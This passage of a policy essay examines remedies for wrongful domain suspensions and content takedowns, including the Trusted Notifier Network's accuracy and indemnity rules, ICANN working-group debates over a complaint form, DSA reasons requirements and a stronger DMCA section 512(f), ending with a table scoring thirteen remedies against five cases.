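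CircleID's *Trusted Notifier Network (TNN) Core Concept 1*, the first of these articles, sets four conditions for every notice:

- The sender has confirmed the abuse with the victim or brand owner.
- The victim has agreed to cover the intermediary's legal losses if the notice is wrong.
- A person has reviewed the notice.
- The sender's notices remain at least 98% accurate.

In return, intermediaries promise to review these notices first. A sender that falls below the standard faces probation, suspension or permanent removal. Kwan expects this threat to work because a vendor that lost this priority could lose all its clients to competitors whose notices are handled faster.

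Kwan gives the example of a vendor that finds 1,000 suspicious cases for a bank and knows that 100 of them don't meet the accepted definition of DNS abuse. Today it will probably send all 1,000, because it faces no penalty for the bad ones. The network's rules give it a reason to drop the bad ones, but it doesn't have to drop them all. If it sends the 900 good notices and 18 bad ones, it is still just over 98% accurate.

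Checking the 98% accuracy figure would require a large random sample. If the network examined 100 notices from a vendor that was really 95% accurate, the vendor would have about a 12% chance of passing, with no more than two mistakes found. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly show that the vendor fell short. If the network instead counted a notice as accurate whenever an intermediary acted on it, the figure would have the same weakness as other removal rates.

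The most unusual part of the Trusted Notifier Network is its promise to cover legal losses. CircleID's *Trusted Notifier Network (TNN) Core Concept 2* describes how the victim indemnifies the vendor, the vendor indemnifies the network, and the network indemnifies the intermediary. Kwan thinks this matters most for small registrars and hosts outside the United States, which may want to act against abuse but can't afford a lawsuit.

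An executive at a large registrar told Kwan that a not-for-profit with few assets might be unable to pay. Someone at a large Asian-Pacific platform thought their company would rarely claim, because legal action could cost more than the loss. Kwan's answer to both concerns is a Good Faith Action Fund, paid for from membership fees, which would settle eligible losses without a lawsuit. The fund would help if it held enough money, but a network less than a year old is unlikely to have built up much.

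The indemnity could help or harm an innocent domain owner. It makes the sender responsible for mistakes, which should encourage care, but it also reduces the intermediary's cost of a wrongful suspension, and so its reason to check. Kwan hopes that intermediaries will eventually no longer need to judge each sender's credibility themselves. If they also stop looking at the pages, only the sender will have checked them. The fund pays intermediaries that lose money, not the owner whose website they took down, so the owner may bear the full cost of the mistake unless the owner brings a claim.

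These risks would be smaller if each intermediary kept checking a random sample and the fund also compensated innocent owners. Older schemes offer a partial model. TWNIC's *Trusted Notifier* describes written agreements between a notifier and a registry or registrar, under which the registry or registrar still makes the decision. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Trusted Notifiers* says that operators typically expect notifiers to have expertise, send clearly actionable notices, and commit to not overwhelming the operators' staff.

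The network is still small. According to CircleID's *Where Does the Trusted Notifier Fit?*, two or three intermediaries were joining each month before ICANN opened applications for new domain endings, which then took up much of the industry's attention. At that rate, about 14 to 21 would have joined in seven months. Realtime Register, a wholesale domain company, says it joined to get more consistent and reliable reports. Kwan accepts that laws such as the DSA are effective, but argues that phishing crosses the borders where they stop applying, so a private network could reach companies that no single regulator can.

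### Reasons that someone can answer

None of these measures will catch every mistake, so owners also need a way to get their sites back. To contest a takedown, they first have to know what they are accused of. The notice about the 73 domains gave no evidence about any particular one, so even an honest customer would have had little specific to dispute.

Article 17 of the DSA sets a higher standard for hosting companies, including platforms. When they remove content or close an account, they must normally give the user a clear and specific explanation. It has to cover the facts behind the decision, the law or term the content broke, whether software was involved, and how to appeal. The article does not cover registrars that only sell domain names.

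A registrar could give similar reasons for each domain, stating the reported address, the type of abuse, the date someone confirmed it, and why a narrower step wouldn't work. This could also prevent mistakes, since an employee who had to write a line about each of 73 domains might have noticed that four were never in the account. If software wrote the lines, it would at least have had to find some evidence for each domain.

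Detailed reasons can help criminals learn how a company detects them. The ICANN Business Constituency warned the working group not to publish a "blueprint" of detection thresholds. But the registrar can tell a customer the address of a fake bank login page without explaining how it found the page, and a real phisher already knows the page is there.

An appeal channel needs a deadline, a receipt for each message, and someone with the power to restore the domain. The appeal should normally be decided by someone who didn't make the first decision. Samantha Shokin used an appeal form twice, but got her video back only after a reporter contacted the complainant.

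### The complaint form that Badii asked for

In July, Farzaneh Badii asked ICANN's working group to require every registrar to give customers a form for complaining about a suspension, rather than a full complaints procedure. The requirement could take "just one sentence in the recommendation", according to *when ADC leads to bulk suspension and sweeps in innocent registrants*.

NCSG (2025) warned in August 2025 that associated domain checks could lead to disproportionate suspensions, and asked that customers be informed and have a meaningful chance to respond. It was also disappointed that other groups had not made remedies a priority. ICANN then consulted the public on which DNS abuse problems to tackle and received 27 comments. ICANN (2025) records overall support for starting with two topics: associated domain checks and unrestricted API access for customers who register domains in bulk.

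The Business Constituency went further than Badii in March 2026. It wanted registrars to provide a public web form or email address, let customers submit evidence, and review each request in good faith. It also suggested measuring how many requests succeeded and how long innocent customers waited to get their domains back. It said the procedure should stay manageable and not become an endless series of appeals.

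By May the argument had moved to whether the working group could require any of this. In GNSO's *DNS Abuse PDP1-May11* (2026), a meeting transcript, Badii disagreed with government and commercial representatives who considered remedies out of scope. Badii said that if registrars' contracts already provided a remedy, someone should point to the paragraphs. In July Ching Chiao, writing for the Business Constituency, said enforcement methods were outside the group's remit. That position gives registrars more freedom over the decisions that customers most need to challenge, though it doesn't directly contradict the constituency's request for a web form.

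There is a reasonable case for dealing with remedies elsewhere, because a customer can lose a domain without any associated domain check and would need the same form. Some members feared that a rule covering only these checks would produce a piecemeal system. In June, NCSG accepted that the GNSO Council could take up a common standard for all suspensions, as long as the Council treated this as a priority. NCSG's presentation included wording for recommendation 7 that would have sent the issue to the Council. In the August report, however, recommendation 7 is about measuring the policy's effectiveness, and none of the eight recommendations refers remedies to the Council.

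Eberhard Lisse, of the group for country-code registries, thought recourse was clearly within scope and "worth dying in a ditch over". He has the better argument on the form. The group's charter raised the question of remedies, and a policy that makes registrars look for more domains to suspend will probably cause some extra mistakes. Registrars could be required to provide a contact point without being told which domains to suspend. Lisse saw a difficulty for any remedy when the customer and the registrar are in different countries. A contact point would help there too, because an email costs much less than a foreign lawsuit.

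The August report proposes a review after two years, but its stated aims are consistent checks, enforceable duties and faster disruption of abuse campaigns, with no mention of wrongful suspensions. The Business Constituency's figures on successful requests would capture some of these suspensions, but would miss those whose owners never complain.

Public comments closed on 28 September 2026, according to *Reminder* (Kubi, 2026). The working group can still add the sentence to its final report.

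### A version of section 512(f) that senders would notice

Congress could strengthen the law against false copyright notices. It could amend section 512(f) to require that the sender's belief be reasonable, as Channel 781 argued the law already does, or set a fixed minimum payment so that victims don't have to prove how much they lost. It could also extend the penalty of perjury to the claim of infringement.

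A fixed payment to victims of wrong notices could change a bulk sender's costs even if few people sued. Suppose a vendor sends a million notices, 1% are wrong, and 1% of the victims sue and win $5,000 each. The vendor pays $500,000, or 50 cents per notice. At $40 an hour, 50 cents would pay for 45 seconds of a reviewer's time, enough to open most links and check whether they lead to the right work.

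The same payment might deter a photographer from complaining about a stolen picture if they aren't sure whether the use is fair. Congress could limit the fixed payment to mistakes that anyone would notice by looking at the page, such as a missing file or two articles with nothing in common. That would cover the false notice against Press Gazette, if anyone could identify the sender. It wouldn't help Channel 781, whose dispute was about whether the use was lawful.

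Section 512(f) also doesn't cover most of the domain cases, because it applies only to copyright notices and counter-notices under the DMCA. If its penalty were stronger, a sender could avoid it by reporting the same page as phishing.

### Thirteen remedies and five cases

The table below shows how each remedy would have applied to itch.io, the .online domain that Radix suspended, the 73 domains, Channel 781 and Samantha Shokin. For Channel 781, the harm considered is the loss of the whole account, because most of these rules would still have let YouTube remove the fifteen videos. For the 73 domains, it is the suspension of any that were innocent or belonged to someone else.

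The entries are reasoned judgements, not experimental results. They assume the company follows the rule and reviewers notice obvious mistakes. "Perhaps" means the outcome depends on a disputed fact or on how strictly the company applies the rule.

An automatic halt probably wouldn't have prevented the .online domain's suspension, because the project was too small to trigger one. Radix could have avoided the suspension by relying on Google's browser warning instead. Sender scores might have helped Shokin, because Media Nov was a new company and a person might have checked its claim. They would have done little for itch.io, since one mistake hardly changes the score of a vendor that sends many complaints. The Trusted Notifier Network would have required someone to confirm the itch.io report with Funko, but Funko says the page imitated an official site, so Funko might have approved the notice.

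No single remedy would have prevented the harm in all five cases. The best pair is an automatic halt and a working appeal channel. The halt addresses the three cases where the action went far beyond the complaint, and an appeal could have shortened the harm in the other two.

| Remedy | Itch.io | Radix | 73 domains | Channel 781 | Shokin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint goes first to whoever can remove the item | Prevented | Perhaps prevented | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
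| Graduated, time-limited action | Perhaps prevented | Prevented | Shortened | Prevented | Nothing |
| Pause when the owner replies | Perhaps prevented | Nothing | Nothing | Perhaps prevented | Nothing |
| Automatic halt | Prevented | Nothing | Perhaps prevented | Perhaps prevented | Nothing |
| Structured evidence | Perhaps prevented | Perhaps prevented | Nothing | Nothing | Perhaps prevented |
| Sender scores | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Perhaps prevented |
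| Fees or deposits | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Perhaps prevented |
| Suspending abusive senders (Article 23) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Trusted flaggers (Article 22) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Trusted Notifier Network | Perhaps prevented | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Reasons for each domain or item | Nothing | Perhaps shortened | Perhaps prevented | Nothing | Perhaps shortened |
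| Working appeal channel | Shortened | Shortened | Shortened | Perhaps shortened | Shortened |
| Stronger section 512(f) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Perhaps prevented, with a reasonableness test | Perhaps prevented |
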